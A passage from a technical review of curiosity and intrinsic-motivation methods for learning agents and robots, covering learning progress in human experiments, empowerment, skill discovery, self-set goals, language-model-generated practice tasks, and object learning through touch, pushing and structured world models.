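where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at that family, and LP is the difference in that share between the earlier and later attempts. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. This model explained the choices of 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others better than models with only one of the terms or random choice.

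Following their progress seemed to keep people away from the unlearnable family. The players who were told to learn spent 37% of their choices on it, compared with 23% for the others. Of the people who mainly followed their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly avoided families they were good at.

This comparison does not show that following progress caused the better results. Ten and colleagues inferred each person's strategy from the same choices that gave them their practice, and people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow. The average weight on progress was small (0.08 for the free players and 0.06 for the others), with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in both groups. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, so they tended to choose families in which they were not improving.

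Later experiments found a similar influence. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with partly predictable sequences of events. People tended to stay where they were learning faster and, when they left, to go where they could expect to learn and where things looked new. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) reported the same preferences for learning and novelty in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game.

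Other evidence suggests that people can also get stuck on noise. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched for money in a network of 61 pictures, where each choice led to another picture. In one part of the network, most choices led to one of 50 pictures at random. Each person searched five times. Even after finding a reward, people who could still hope for a larger one kept returning to the random part, and their searches did not get shorter.

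They had learned how the network worked, since 30 of the 57 people analysed could later draw the whole path to the reward. An agent driven by information gain would have stopped seeking out the random part, and a model driven by novelty matched their behaviour better. Ten and colleagues' players learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could see themselves improving, whereas Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants got no such feedback on the way to a reward and saw only one new picture after another.

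## Rewarding control and practising self-chosen goals

Prediction error, disagreement and learning progress can all draw an agent to things it cannot change. Rewards for control instead measure how many different results the agent can bring about from its current state, or how well it reaches goals it has set itself.

### Counting what the agent can do

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing motor commands, and its sensors receive whatever follows. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

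empowerment(s) = max over p(m) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | M) ]

Here p(m) is a probability distribution over the commands available in state s. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next sensory state, and H(S′ | M) is the uncertainty that remains once the command is known. The difference is the *mutual information* between command and result, or how much the result reveals about the command. Because the formula takes the maximum over all distributions, empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

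If every command has one certain result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square up, down, left or right and senses its position. In the open it can reach four squares, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the robot can only reach the two neighbouring squares or stay where it is, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

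Unreliable commands add less to an agent's measured control. Suppose a robot can only stay still or try to move right, and the second command works half the time. If it chooses both equally often, its new position gives an average of 0.31 bits of information about the command. The maximum is 0.32 bits, reached when it tries to move 40% of the time. For larger problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly raises the probabilities of commands whose results differ most from the average.

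Randomness that the agent cannot influence adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out, so neither the fan nor a flickering screen provides any empowerment. A button that brings up a new random picture provides at most one bit, because the agent controls only whether the picture changes. But a television with 100 channels, each showing its own fixed picture, provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment could stay near the remote control.

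### Beside a box

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an infinite grid and gave the agent a fifth command, to do nothing. The effect appears after only two steps if the agent starts next to the box and senses both its own position and the box's.

| Situation | Distinguishable results after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Next to a fixed box | 11 | 3.46 bits |
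| Next to a movable box | 16 | 4.00 bits |

The fixed box puts two squares out of the agent's reach, its own and the one behind it. The movable box blocks neither, and it adds new combinations of agent and box positions. For example, the agent can push the box and step back, or step away from the box and return. Both sequences bring the agent back to where it began, but only the first moves the box.

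Over five steps, Klyubin and colleagues calculated 5.93 bits in the open, as little as 5.86 near a fixed box and up to 7.79 near a movable one. The 7.79 bits correspond to about 221 combinations of positions, compared with 61 squares in the open. The formula was the same in each case, so the values differed only because the world responded differently. Guided by this measure, the table-top arm would move towards the ball and the wooden box, and would tend slightly to avoid the glued mug.

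The movable box adds to empowerment only if the agent can sense it. When the agent sensed only its own position, its empowerment was the same next to the movable box as in the open. The fixed box still lowered empowerment because it blocked the agent's way.

Empowerment does not replace curiosity. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as a way to identify preferred states once the agent knows how the world responds. An arm that has never pushed a box cannot know that the box adds to its options. An agent with high empowerment also has no reason to explore further, however little it knows. Maximising empowerment will not take an agent somewhere with few options, such as a narrow parking space, even if the task requires it.

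An agent can accomplish some tasks by keeping its options open. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) used empowerment to steer a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top, without an instruction to keep the pole upright. Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems that empowerment has solved, but they also noted that there was very little experience using it on real robots.

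### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. With five commands there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. *Skill discovery* avoids listing them by training a limited repertoire of behaviours. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a code z at random, and the policy chooses its commands from both the sensory state and the code. A second network, the observer, sees the starting state s₀ and a later state s₊ and guesses which code the policy received. The reward is

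r = log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ]

where q is the probability that the observer gives to the correct code and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely codes, p is 1/8. A confident correct guess earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits, a probability of one half earns 2 bits, and a blind guess earns nothing. The policy therefore learns to behave differently for each code. On average the reward never exceeds the mutual information between code and result, so it provides a lower estimate of empowerment over whole behaviours.

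The reward does not require the differences to matter. The arm could hold its gripper at eight heights a millimetre apart, and an observer with precise sensors would identify every code. This earns the same 3 bits as pushing the ball to eight different places. With more codes, the arm could use ever finer differences. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, point out that if sensor readings are continuous and have little noise, trivial behaviour can make the mutual information grow without limit.

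### Keeping only what the agent can control

To guess the code, the observer has to encode what it sees. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies what the resulting latent representations retain when training maximises empowerment. The observer has two encoders. The *forward* representation encodes the starting state and reflects what the agent can do from there. The *backward* representation encodes the later state and reflects how the agent could have reached it.

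In one example, an agent stands next to a door that is either locked or open. It gets there the same way in both cases, so the backward representations are the same. The forward representations differ because the open door gives the agent more control over what happens next. Earlier methods used the same encoder for both states. In a small test world, forcing two states with the same forward representation to also share a backward one reduced the estimated empowerment from 0.69 to 0.

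Bastankhah and colleagues divided the world into three parts:

- what the commands affect, such as the arm and the ball;
- what the commands cannot affect but which changes what they do, such as a timer that locks and unlocks a drawer;
- what does neither, such as the fan.

They proved that an agent can reach maximum empowerment with skills that ignore the third part completely, and that both representations then ignore it too. The proof assumes that the agent senses the full state of the world, that the observer guesses as well as possible, and that the representations keep only what the observer needs. It also assumes that, among policies with the same results, the agent uses one whose commands depend least on the state, because other policies can be just as empowered and still react to the fan.

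Guaranteeing that the representations keep everything relevant requires stronger assumptions. The parts that matter for control must change without randomness, and for any two of their states there must be a third from which the agent can reach both in the same fixed number of steps. The backward representation then distinguishes all of these states. Bastankhah and colleagues showed that without such conditions, the two representations together can miss something relevant.

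They tested the theory on a point moving through a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through a camera, adding irrelevant, gradually changing noise to each. Changing a relevant input altered the representation roughly a thousand or more times as much as changing a noisy one. They then froze the representations and used them to train new agents on tasks. In all three settings, these agents earned more reward than agents that received the noisy sensor data directly. The noise was separate from everything else in the scene, which makes it easier to filter out than a fan that the moving arm partly hides.

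The inverse model in Ivashkov and colleagues' dot world had a similar filtering effect, but it learned from commands that someone else had recorded, so what it learned depended on how those commands were chosen. If whoever drove the arm always moved it left when a screen showed 1, the screen would help the encoder recover the command, and the encoder would keep information about the screen. Bastankhah and colleagues found that one method based on an inverse model retained noise in its representations when the policy that collected the data had reacted even partly to that noise. Maximising empowerment removes this dependence because it also determines how the agent collects its experience.

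### Going where more is possible

Skill discovery trains an agent to do different things from a given state, but not to move to states with more options, as maximising empowerment requires. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues combined the two by training two policies. The first learns skills, and the average reward these skills earn from a state serves as an estimate of its empowerment, which the second policy receives as its reward. In every training episode, the second policy acts first, and then the program draws a random code and runs one skill from wherever the agent has arrived.

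In one test, a simulated four-legged robot shared a closed arena with a ball. When the observer could use all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, the second policy moved the robot to the middle of the arena and the skills spread out from there. When the observer could use only the ball's position, the second policy moved the robot to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. In another test, a gripper moved behind three blocks and stayed there, ready to knock them in different directions. Agents trained with two earlier methods for maximising empowerment mostly stayed still or failed to remain near the objects.

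The largest test was Crafter, a game in which the player collects materials, makes tools and fights enemies. After a billion steps without reward from the game, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without game rewards after the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, made tools, avoided or killed enemies, and in one run enclosed itself with plants and crafting tables. Rewarding control also rewards survival, because a dead agent has no influence on anything, but an agent rewarded only for surviving learned no complex crafting.

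The results depended heavily on the choice of variables. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the items the agent was carrying. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could gain control over them by harming itself. Many of the game's achievements consist of collecting or making things, so this choice also directed the agent towards what the benchmark counts. When the observer used all the variables of the four-legged robot, one version of the method learned to exploit tiny differences and scored highly without doing anything meaningful. The Crafter agent also received 1,345 symbolic values instead of pictures, and rewards for control scored weakly in the image-based tests of Keller and colleagues.

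### Choosing a goal and trying to reach it

An agent can also learn control by setting itself one goal after another. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a family of methods that work in this way. Their main version repeats these steps:

1. It chooses an object and then a random goal for it, such as a path for the ball to follow.
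2. It searches its memory for the past movement that brought this object closest to the goal, starting from a similar situation.
3. It repeats that movement with a random change.
4. It records what happened to every object, whatever the goal was.
5. It estimates its progress, and more often chooses objects that it is getting better at moving.

Suppose the arm's goal is to move the ball 30 centimetres to the left, and it has stored a sweep that moved the ball 22 centimetres. It changes the sweep a little, misses the ball and pushes the wooden box. The attempt fails, but the arm can now use the new sweep as a starting point for any goal that involves the box.

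To measure progress, the agent uses one attempt in five to repeat its best movement without a change. It then compares the result with what happened when it last pursued the most similar goal:

r = (distance of the earlier result from the goal) − (distance of the new result from the goal)

If the earlier result missed the present goal by 8 centimetres and the new one misses by 5, the reward is 3. The agent keeps a running average of these rewards for each object. An object that it cannot move gives zero, and one that moves at random gives little on average. This is again learning progress, but for reaching goals instead of making predictions.

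Random changes to a movement can easily destroy what made it useful. If an agent has to grasp a stick before it can reach a toy, a change at the start of the movement will usually make it miss the stick. Forestier and colleagues therefore changed only the part of the movement that came after the target object had begun to move. In a simulated arm with sticks and toys, attempts to move the stick succeeded 95% of the time with this rule, compared with 7% when the change affected the whole movement. For the toy, the figures were 53% and 0.9%.

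### One tool that works another

Forestier and colleagues ran their main robot experiment on Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid that used one arm with four joints. Two joysticks stood in front of it. The right one steered a small robot, which could push a tennis ball around a sloping arena, while the left one controlled nothing. A fast ball switched on a ring of lights, and a ball that touched the edge produced a sound. To make a sound, Poppy had to push the right joystick so that the small robot pushed the ball to the edge.

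There were 15 objects, counting the hand, the light and the sound. The robot could influence seven of them. Of the other eight, two were robots that moved at random and six never moved. Twenty numbers described each arm movement, and 310 described its results.

Random movements shifted the left joystick 2.9% of the time. While practising with the left joystick, the robot hit the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and while practising with the right joystick, it moved the toy robot in 23% of attempts. Each object it learned to move made the next discovery much more likely. The table shows the typical share of possible final positions, or of possible light and sound values, that each method produced by the end of its runs.

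| How the robot chose what to do | Left joystick | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Goals for the ball only | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Goals for all objects at once | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Goals for a random object | 18% | 11% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
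| Goals for the object with most progress | 22% | 18% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Objects in an order set by the researchers | 26% | 17% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The robot that practised only with the ball did no better than one that moved at random. The result was similar in a Minecraft world, where the agent had to find a pickaxe, break through blocks and push a cart. Agents that set goals only for the cart never moved it, while agents that chose goals by progress typically reached 11% of 1,000 test goals for the cart.

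Choosing objects by learning progress worked better than choosing them at random, but the gain was small compared with that from having separate goals for each object. In the simulated world with sticks and toys, both methods worked about equally well until the researchers added objects that the arm could not control. Following progress then helped the agent waste fewer attempts on those objects. The effect of separate goals is harder to isolate, because the agents with goals for all objects at once also changed the whole movement instead of only its later part.

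The designers had supplied this division into objects, so the learning program received its 310 numbers already sorted into 15 groups, one for each object. A model of the arm gave the position of the hand, sensors read the joysticks, and a camera system tracked the ball. The program therefore started with much of what Le Hir and colleagues' agent had to extract from its transitions, and with a body model of the kind that Chen and colleagues' humanoid had to learn. It discovered for itself which objects it could move, how to move them and which ones it could use to affect others.

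Goal practice can also run on very small machines. Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026), in *tinyDSM*, built a robot with a volume of 36 cubic centimetres whose program, apart from the camera system, takes up 9 kilobytes. It chooses which skill to practise by novelty, progress and difficulty. For a skill with one measured quantity, it scores each attempt as

fitness = 1 − |result − target| / permitted error

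If the robot moves 9 centimetres when the target is 10 and the permitted error is 4, the fitness is 0.75. The robot typically counts a skill as learned at a fitness of about 0.95. Within 15 minutes it progressed from moving straight and turning to patterns such as a square. But its designers had given it the list of skills, told it which ones depended on others, and supplied rules about how motion works. The robot chose what to practise next from that list and had to learn what its motor commands did.

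### Practice tasks from a language model

A program that can write its own tasks can practise beyond a list of skills or a fixed set of goal variables. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use a language model to invent the practice tasks. Their system, Robotics Agent Teams (RATs), looks at a simulated scene, proposes several tasks in words and picks one. It then writes a program to control the robot, checks the result step by step and tries again if it fails. When it succeeds, it saves useful parts of the program in a library of skills. The language model does not change, so everything the system learns is in this library and in a record of past failures.

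The system chooses the task with the highest product of two scores:

novelty = average of 1/√(n + 1) over the task's combinations of object and skill

difficulty = 4 × r × (1 − r)

where n is how often the robot has tried a combination, and r is the average success rate of the skills that the task needs. The difficulty score is highest, at 1, when r is one half. To avoid trusting a skill after one lucky success, the system uses a cautious estimate of r that is lower when there have been few attempts.

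In one recorded round, the system considered five tasks, including closing a drawer, putting a cloth into it and lifting a tissue box. All the combinations were new, so the tasks' scores differed only because of difficulty. Closing the drawer had an estimated success rate of 0.9 and scored 0.36. Putting the cloth inside needed a skill that was not in the library, so the system assumed a success rate of 0.05, which gave a score of 0.19. The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 attempts, which gave a cautious estimate of 0.193 and a score of 0.62. The robot therefore tried to lift the tissue box. It failed four times because it did not grasp the box near its centre, and the system then proposed a new helper program to correct this.

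This rule favours tasks of medium difficulty and, unlike learning progress, does not measure whether the robot is improving. A task that succeeds half the time by chance would keep a difficulty score of 1 forever. The novelty score limits this problem because it falls to 0.5 after three attempts and to 0.1 after 99.

Zhang and colleagues gave the system 50 rounds of practice, then tested it on 60 new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. They tried the resulting library both with a simple agent that writes robot programs and with the full team.

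| Practice before the test | Simple agent | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| 50 rounds of random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| 50 rounds of tasks chosen by score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

The full system with practice beat the simple agent without practice by about 21 percentage points, but 13 of those points came from the team's planning, checking and repeated attempts. Practice chosen by score added 8 or 9 points, while random practice added about 2. The library also raised the simple agent's average success from 40.3% to 49.1% in a different simulator, although success at handing an object from one arm to the other fell from 24% to 20%.

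With skills from LIBERO-PRO, a real robot picked up and placed a cube in 31 of 80 attempts, up from 24, a difference small enough to be chance. Skills learned in another simulator gave clearer gains on two other tasks. The robot swapped two cubes in 7 of 30 attempts instead of none, and closed a drawer in 8 of 30 instead of 2.

This form of play starts with much human knowledge. The language model learned from human writing what drawers and tissue boxes are for, so it can suggest that a drawer might be closed before the robot has ever touched one. The designers also instructed it to be exploratory. Other pre-trained models find named objects in the camera image. The robot began with 13 ready-made functions, including ones that plan a grasp and calculate the joint angles for a given hand position. In LIBERO-PRO, the system also wrote each practice task as a formal specification so the simulator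 could check whether the robot had succeeded.

The robot therefore did not have to learn about its body, the layout of space or the boundaries of objects. It practised combining abilities it already had, on tasks that a person would recognise as tasks. An arm without this knowledge might take many hours to discover that a drawer opens, but it could also set itself goals that nobody has described in words.

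## Learning about objects by touching and pushing them

The table-top arm has to touch a drawer to discover that it opens, or a ball to discover that it rolls. An agent with a general curiosity reward seldom touches objects, because at first it can learn plenty by swinging its arm through the air. Once it makes contact, it has to work out where one object ends and the next begins. If the wooden box stands beside another box of the same colour, the camera shows a single brown patch. If the arm pushes the left half away and the right half stays behind, there are two boxes. If both halves move, there may be one box, or two that the gripper pushed together, and the arm has to try again from another side.

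### Pushing to find edges

In the early 2000s, Metta and Fitzpatrick, in *Better Vision Through Manipulation*, had a robot find the edges of objects by moving its arm into them. They matched the arm's movements against optic flow, the pattern of motion across the camera image. While the arm sweeps through empty space, only the arm moves in step with the motors. When it hits a box, the moving region suddenly grows. If 1,200 pixels move in one frame and 1,900 in the next, the 700 new pixels belong to the box, apart from small changes in the view of the arm. Their outline is the box's edge, even where the box and the table have the same colour.

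*Grounding vision through experimental manipulation*, by Fitzpatrick and Metta, describes this as following chains of events outwards from the robot's body. Their humanoid robot, Cog, identified its arm as whatever moved when its motors ran, and the box as whatever moved when the arm hit it. Cog could then use the outlines as training examples and learn to find an object's edges without touching it again. Programmers had supplied the sweeping movement, so Cog did not have to discover that it could learn by hitting things.

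A grasp can reveal more than a push, because the robot can look at a held object from several sides. Natale, Orabona and colleagues, in *From sensorimotor development to object perception*, tried this with Babybot, a robot with two cameras, an arm and a five-fingered hand. Babybot first had to recognise its hand. A program moved the wrist back and forth, and the robot selected the pixels that moved with the same period as its joint readings. It learned to reach by following its hand with its cameras and storing the postures of its arm and head together whenever the arm stopped. From these pairs, a network learned which arm posture would bring the hand to whatever the robot was looking at.

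Babybot started learning about an object when a person put it in the robot's palm. Pressure on the palm made the fingers close, and the robot held the object in front of its cameras in four positions. Software divided each image into blobs of uniform colour, and the robot built a statistical description of the blobs that stayed constant as the background changed. This is similar to the search for proto-objects, in which a pattern counts as one thing if it persists when its surroundings change. The robot then dropped the object on the table, looked for matching blobs and tried to pick the object up. It used the weight in its hand and the shape of its fingers to check whether it had succeeded.

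The experimenter had solved the problem of rare contact by handing the robot the object. Natale and colleagues compared the robot's stages to infancy, when the development of perception seems to depend on skill with the hands. They cited evidence that infants are unlikely to perceive weight, hardness or texture before six to nine months, when their grasp becomes more skilful. Infants become sensitive to three-dimensional shape by touch at around 12 to 15 months. Ivaldi, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Object learning through active exploration*, later built visual models of objects step by step on a child-like humanoid robot.

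Other robots learned from large numbers of interactions. *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), by Pulkit Agrawal, Ashvin Nair and colleagues, describes a real robot that poked objects more than 100,000 times over 400 hours. The team trained a forward and an inverse model together on the results, and the robot used them to move objects to target positions. *The Curious Robot*, published the same year by Lerrel Pinto, Dhiraj Gandhi and colleagues, describes a robot that pushed, poked, grasped and looked at objects. The team used the resulting 130,000 data points to train a single network to recognise visual features. Neither robot had a curiosity reward, despite the second paper's title. Because contact with objects is otherwise rare, both groups chose kinds of movement that usually produce it.

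### Curiosity with objects built in

Curiosity can lead an agent to objects if handling them is easy enough. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated room. It could turn, move and see through a camera, and it could apply forces to any object in view and near enough, without an arm or physical contact. One network learned to predict how the world behaves. Another learned to predict how wrong the first would be, so that the agent could choose commands likely to produce large errors.

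According to NeuroAILab, which ran the experiment, the agent first learned how its own motion changed the view. Its training error then rose again as it spent more time playing with the object. On interactions held back from training, it predicted much better than an agent that had moved at random. When there were two objects, it gathered them together and played with both at once, while the random agent did neither. The simulation also helped, because the command contained a separate set of six numbers for the force and torque on each object.

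Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, built objects into the world model itself. Their system, CEE-US, receives a list of numbers for each object, such as its position, orientation and speed. Its forward model is a *graph neural network*, which treats objects as points and lets each pair exchange a message:

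message from j to i = f(sᵢ, sⱼ, c)

predicted change in i = g(sᵢ, c, all messages to i combined)

Here sᵢ is the state of object i, and c contains the robot's own state and its command. The model uses the same two learned functions, f and g, for every object, so when the gripper pushes one cube, the model learns something about all the cubes. A standard network receives all the numbers in one long list and has to learn separately what happens when the gripper touches each object.

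The agent trained several such models and planned movements whose outcomes they would disagree about. Sancaktar and colleagues compared it with four other curious agents. One also planned ahead but used standard networks. The other three each trained a policy on a different established reward: the disagreement of standard networks, the error of random network distillation, or the prediction error of a forward model.

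In the simpler of two simulated worlds, a ball-shaped agent could push a light cube, a heavy cube, a pyramid and a cylinder around a walled area. After 25 rounds of training, the structured models' uncertainty was already concentrated near the objects. The standard networks needed more than 100 rounds to give useful estimates, and their uncertainty was also high near the walls. The three agents without planning mostly moved through open space or along the walls.

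The second world had a simulated robot arm with a gripper and several blocks. Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the usual table with a large plane so that blocks could not fall off. They also removed each block's position relative to the gripper from the data, because including it would have revealed to the model which relationship matters. CEE-US began to move blocks repeatedly after eight rounds of 2,000 steps, lifted them after about 30 rounds, and often threw, flipped or moved several of them after 50. The agents without planning rarely touched a block even after 300 rounds.

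The researchers then used each agent's recorded experience to train new policies without any further practice. In the first world, the task was to move one object to a chosen place. Policies trained on the experience of the three agents that did not plan succeeded in about 6% of attempts, compared with 20% for the agent that planned with standard networks and 90% for CEE-US, which planned with object structure. In the second world, the task was to pick up a block and place it, and the rates were 18% for the planning agent with standard networks and 43% for CEE-US.

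CEE-US could also plan for a new task directly. When it had to push all four objects in the first world to one place, 70% of them arrived after 100 rounds of free play, compared with 8% for planning with standard networks. After 250 rounds, both reached about 90%, so the structure mainly saved time in this case. But CEE-US also reached 93% with three or five objects, numbers that were not used in training, whereas the standard network could not handle a different number of objects.

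The 300 rounds in the block world correspond to about six and a half hours of real time, which would be practical for a physical robot, but the robot would first have to find the blocks. The simulator gave CEE-US each block's exact position and represented the blocks as separate from one another and from the arm, so CEE-US solved the problem of rare contact without having to find the objects' edges.

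### Uncertainty about touch

In TACEX, published in September 2026, Iten and colleagues used touch instead of objects to focus curiosity. Their agent receives no list of objects, only camera images, touch readings and its own state. They started from the exploration method of Sukhija and colleagues, which favours commands that an ensemble of models disagrees about. That method combines the disagreement about every predicted number into a single length, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), so a few uncertain touch readings can disappear among many uncertain features of the image. TACEX calculates the length U separately for each sense and weights the results:

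bonus = w₁ × U(sight) + w₂ × U(touch) + w₃ × U(robot's own state)

The probability of a command m in state s is then proportional to

exp( [Q(s, m) + λ × bonus] / α )

where Q is the expected reward, α the randomness of the choice and λ the weight of curiosity. Suppose the table-top arm can either swing through an unfamiliar patch of air or close its gripper on the ball.

| Movement | Uncertainty about sight | Uncertainty about touch | Both in one length | Touch alone |
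|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing through the air | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Close on the ball | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An agent using the original method prefers the swing, while one whose bonus depends only on touch prefers the ball. As the models learn what the ball feels like, the bonus for the ball shrinks. A simple reward for pressing on things would stay the same however often the arm pressed on them.

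Iten and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with a two-fingered gripper and one object. The agent received no task reward, and the researchers changed only the weights in the bonus. The agent spent more of its time grasping when the bonus included touch, alone or with sight, than when it covered only sight or only the robot's own state. The results cover five runs per setting.

To test whether the experience was useful, they labelled the recorded transitions afterwards with a reward for lifting the object to a target, then trained a policy on these records alone. A comparison agent practised the task directly, receiving the same reward as it learned. The touch-driven agents interacted with the object much more than the comparison agent did. Policies trained on their records also tended to collect more reward, though Iten and colleagues said only that touch-driven exploration "may yield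 higher" returns. A reward that appears only when the object is near its target gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from, so this comparison mostly shows how hard the task is to discover by chance.

They then put four objects in the scene and measured how evenly the agent spread its grasps. If pᵢ is the share of grasps that went to object i, the effective number of objects is

2^H, where H = −(sum over i of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ)

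If the grasps split equally between two objects, H is 1 bit and the effective number is 2. An equal split over all four objects gives 4. If 90% of grasps go to one object and 5% to each of two others, H is about 0.57 bits and the effective number is about 1.5, although the agent has grasped three objects.

When only touch was weighted, the number was close to 1, so the agent concentrated on a single object. When touch and sight were both weighted, it was about 2. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent paid equal attention to two objects, since a split of 80%, 10%, 10% and 0 gives about 1.9. The difference is plausibly because an agent can see an object it has not yet learned about, but cannot feel one from a distance. The touch-only agent did slightly better on the later lifting task, which involved just one object. Iten and colleagues set the weights by hand and suggested that a later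 version could adjust them during exploration.

Another experiment tested separately whether a robot benefits from sensing touch and from being curious about it. It used π₀, a robot controller that had learned from recorded demonstrations to turn images and written instructions into movements, but had never received touch data. Iten and colleagues left π₀ unchanged and trained a small network to choose the normally random numbers from which π₀ generates each movement. On one task, giving this network touch readings improved its success rate. Adding curiosity about touch gave the best results, while curiosity that left touch out did worse. Across five tasks, curiosity about touch and sight together had the highest average result on each. It also did better than versions that added all the touch readings into a single force, so the location of contact on the finger seems to matter.

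All of these experiments took place in simulation. Iten and colleagues did not test noisy or worn touch sensors, which could produce uncertainty unrelated to the objects. Their reward also does not limit force, so a real arm might break fragile objects, such as a mug, while learning.

### Uncertainty about what a movement will do to the picture

A robot without touch sensors can still be curious about the visual effects of its movements. *Push, See, Predict*, by Orestis Konstantaropoulos, Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues (2025), treats this as a series of stages. According to *Learning to See through Action*, by Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), a network first divides each camera image into a fixed number of objects. A graph-based world model then predicts how these objects will move, and its prediction errors serve as the reward for choosing among ready-made pushes. The pushes collected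 this way improved the system's ability to reproduce images, mainly compared with random pushes or pushes chosen by a simple rule. The designers supplied the pushing movement and the number of objects.

DySCOVER, the system that Zarifis and colleagues published in October 2026, has no division into objects and no ready-made push. It shares its first author with *Baby Sophia*. An encoder compresses each camera image into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. A world model predicts the next code from the current code and the motor command. It also keeps a memory, because a single image cannot show how fast the arm is moving. The agent's reward has two parts:

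r = α × (error in rebuilding the new image) + β × (adjusted error in predicting it)

The first part favours images that look unfamiliar. The second favours movements with unexpected results. Used directly, the prediction error pushed the arm towards large, jerky movements, because a big change in the image is usually hard to predict. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate the usual size of the error, b, for a given image code, command and memory, and defined the adjusted error as

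max(0, log(e) − log(b))

where e is the current error. They also add a tiny constant to e and b to keep the logarithms finite. If the usual error is 0.2 and the current one is 0.4, the reward is log(2) ≈ 0.69. If the error is large but no larger than usual, the reward is zero. This resembles the critic of Bhaskara and Wang, which also subtracts an expected error, except that their critic estimates the error that will remain after training. The reward of Hou and colleagues has the opposite sign and is positive when the current error is lower than expected.

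The adjustment does not remove the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a random screen produces errors of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, and the network estimates the average, 0.5. The agent gets no reward for the low errors and log(1.5) ≈ 0.41 for the high ones, so it averages about 0.2 per step for as long as it watches. The test scenes contained no such screen.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with a human-like hand moved in front of a fixed camera in an otherwise empty scene. After ten million steps, each agent's encoder and decoder had to reproduce the same 3,000 images of the robot in random postures.

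| How the agent chose its movements | Error in reproduced images (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 |
| Unfamiliar images only | 3.24 |
| Prediction error only | 3.12 |
| Both, with unadjusted prediction error | 3.02 |
| Both, with adjusted prediction error | 2.77 |

The agent trained with the full reward therefore had an error 14.5% lower than the agent trained only with curiosity about unfamiliar images, and it matched that agent's final result after about four million steps. When the researchers repeated the two main conditions with three random starts, the variation was about 2% and 4% of the average error, well below the difference between the conditions. The full reward reduced the error by 15.3% when the agent could store only 16,000 images instead of 200,000, and by 9.5% with a different arm.

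These scenes contained only the robot's body. Zarifis and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the effects of its own movements first, so that later surprises would mostly come from objects. They then added objects and ran the trained agents for another million steps. The full system reproduced the object parts of the images with 17% less error than the agent that sought only unfamiliar images, and the robot parts with 24% less. Some of this improvement could have come from the better encoder the full system started with, so they also gave that encoder to an agent that sought only unfamiliar images. The full system still did about 5% better.

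The full system also moved the objects more. In each training cycle of 4,000 steps, it shifted an object by more than five centimetres about 5.5 times, compared with 4.6 times for the agent that sought unfamiliar images. The largest shift averaged 17.9 centimetres, compared with 12.2. Both agents still rarely touched the objects. The experiments included no control task, so they do not show whether a robot could pick something up using what the encoder had learned. An encoding that reproduces a scene accurately can also mix together information about the ball, the box and the arm.

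### Dividing a picture into objects

Object-centric models try to avoid this mixing by storing each thing separately. Many of them use *slot attention*, the method that *Push, See, Predict* used to divide its images. A network first turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A fixed number of *slots*, which are also lists of numbers, then compete for the patches:

share of patch i that goes to slot k = exp(aᵢₖ) / sum over all slots l of exp(aᵢₗ)

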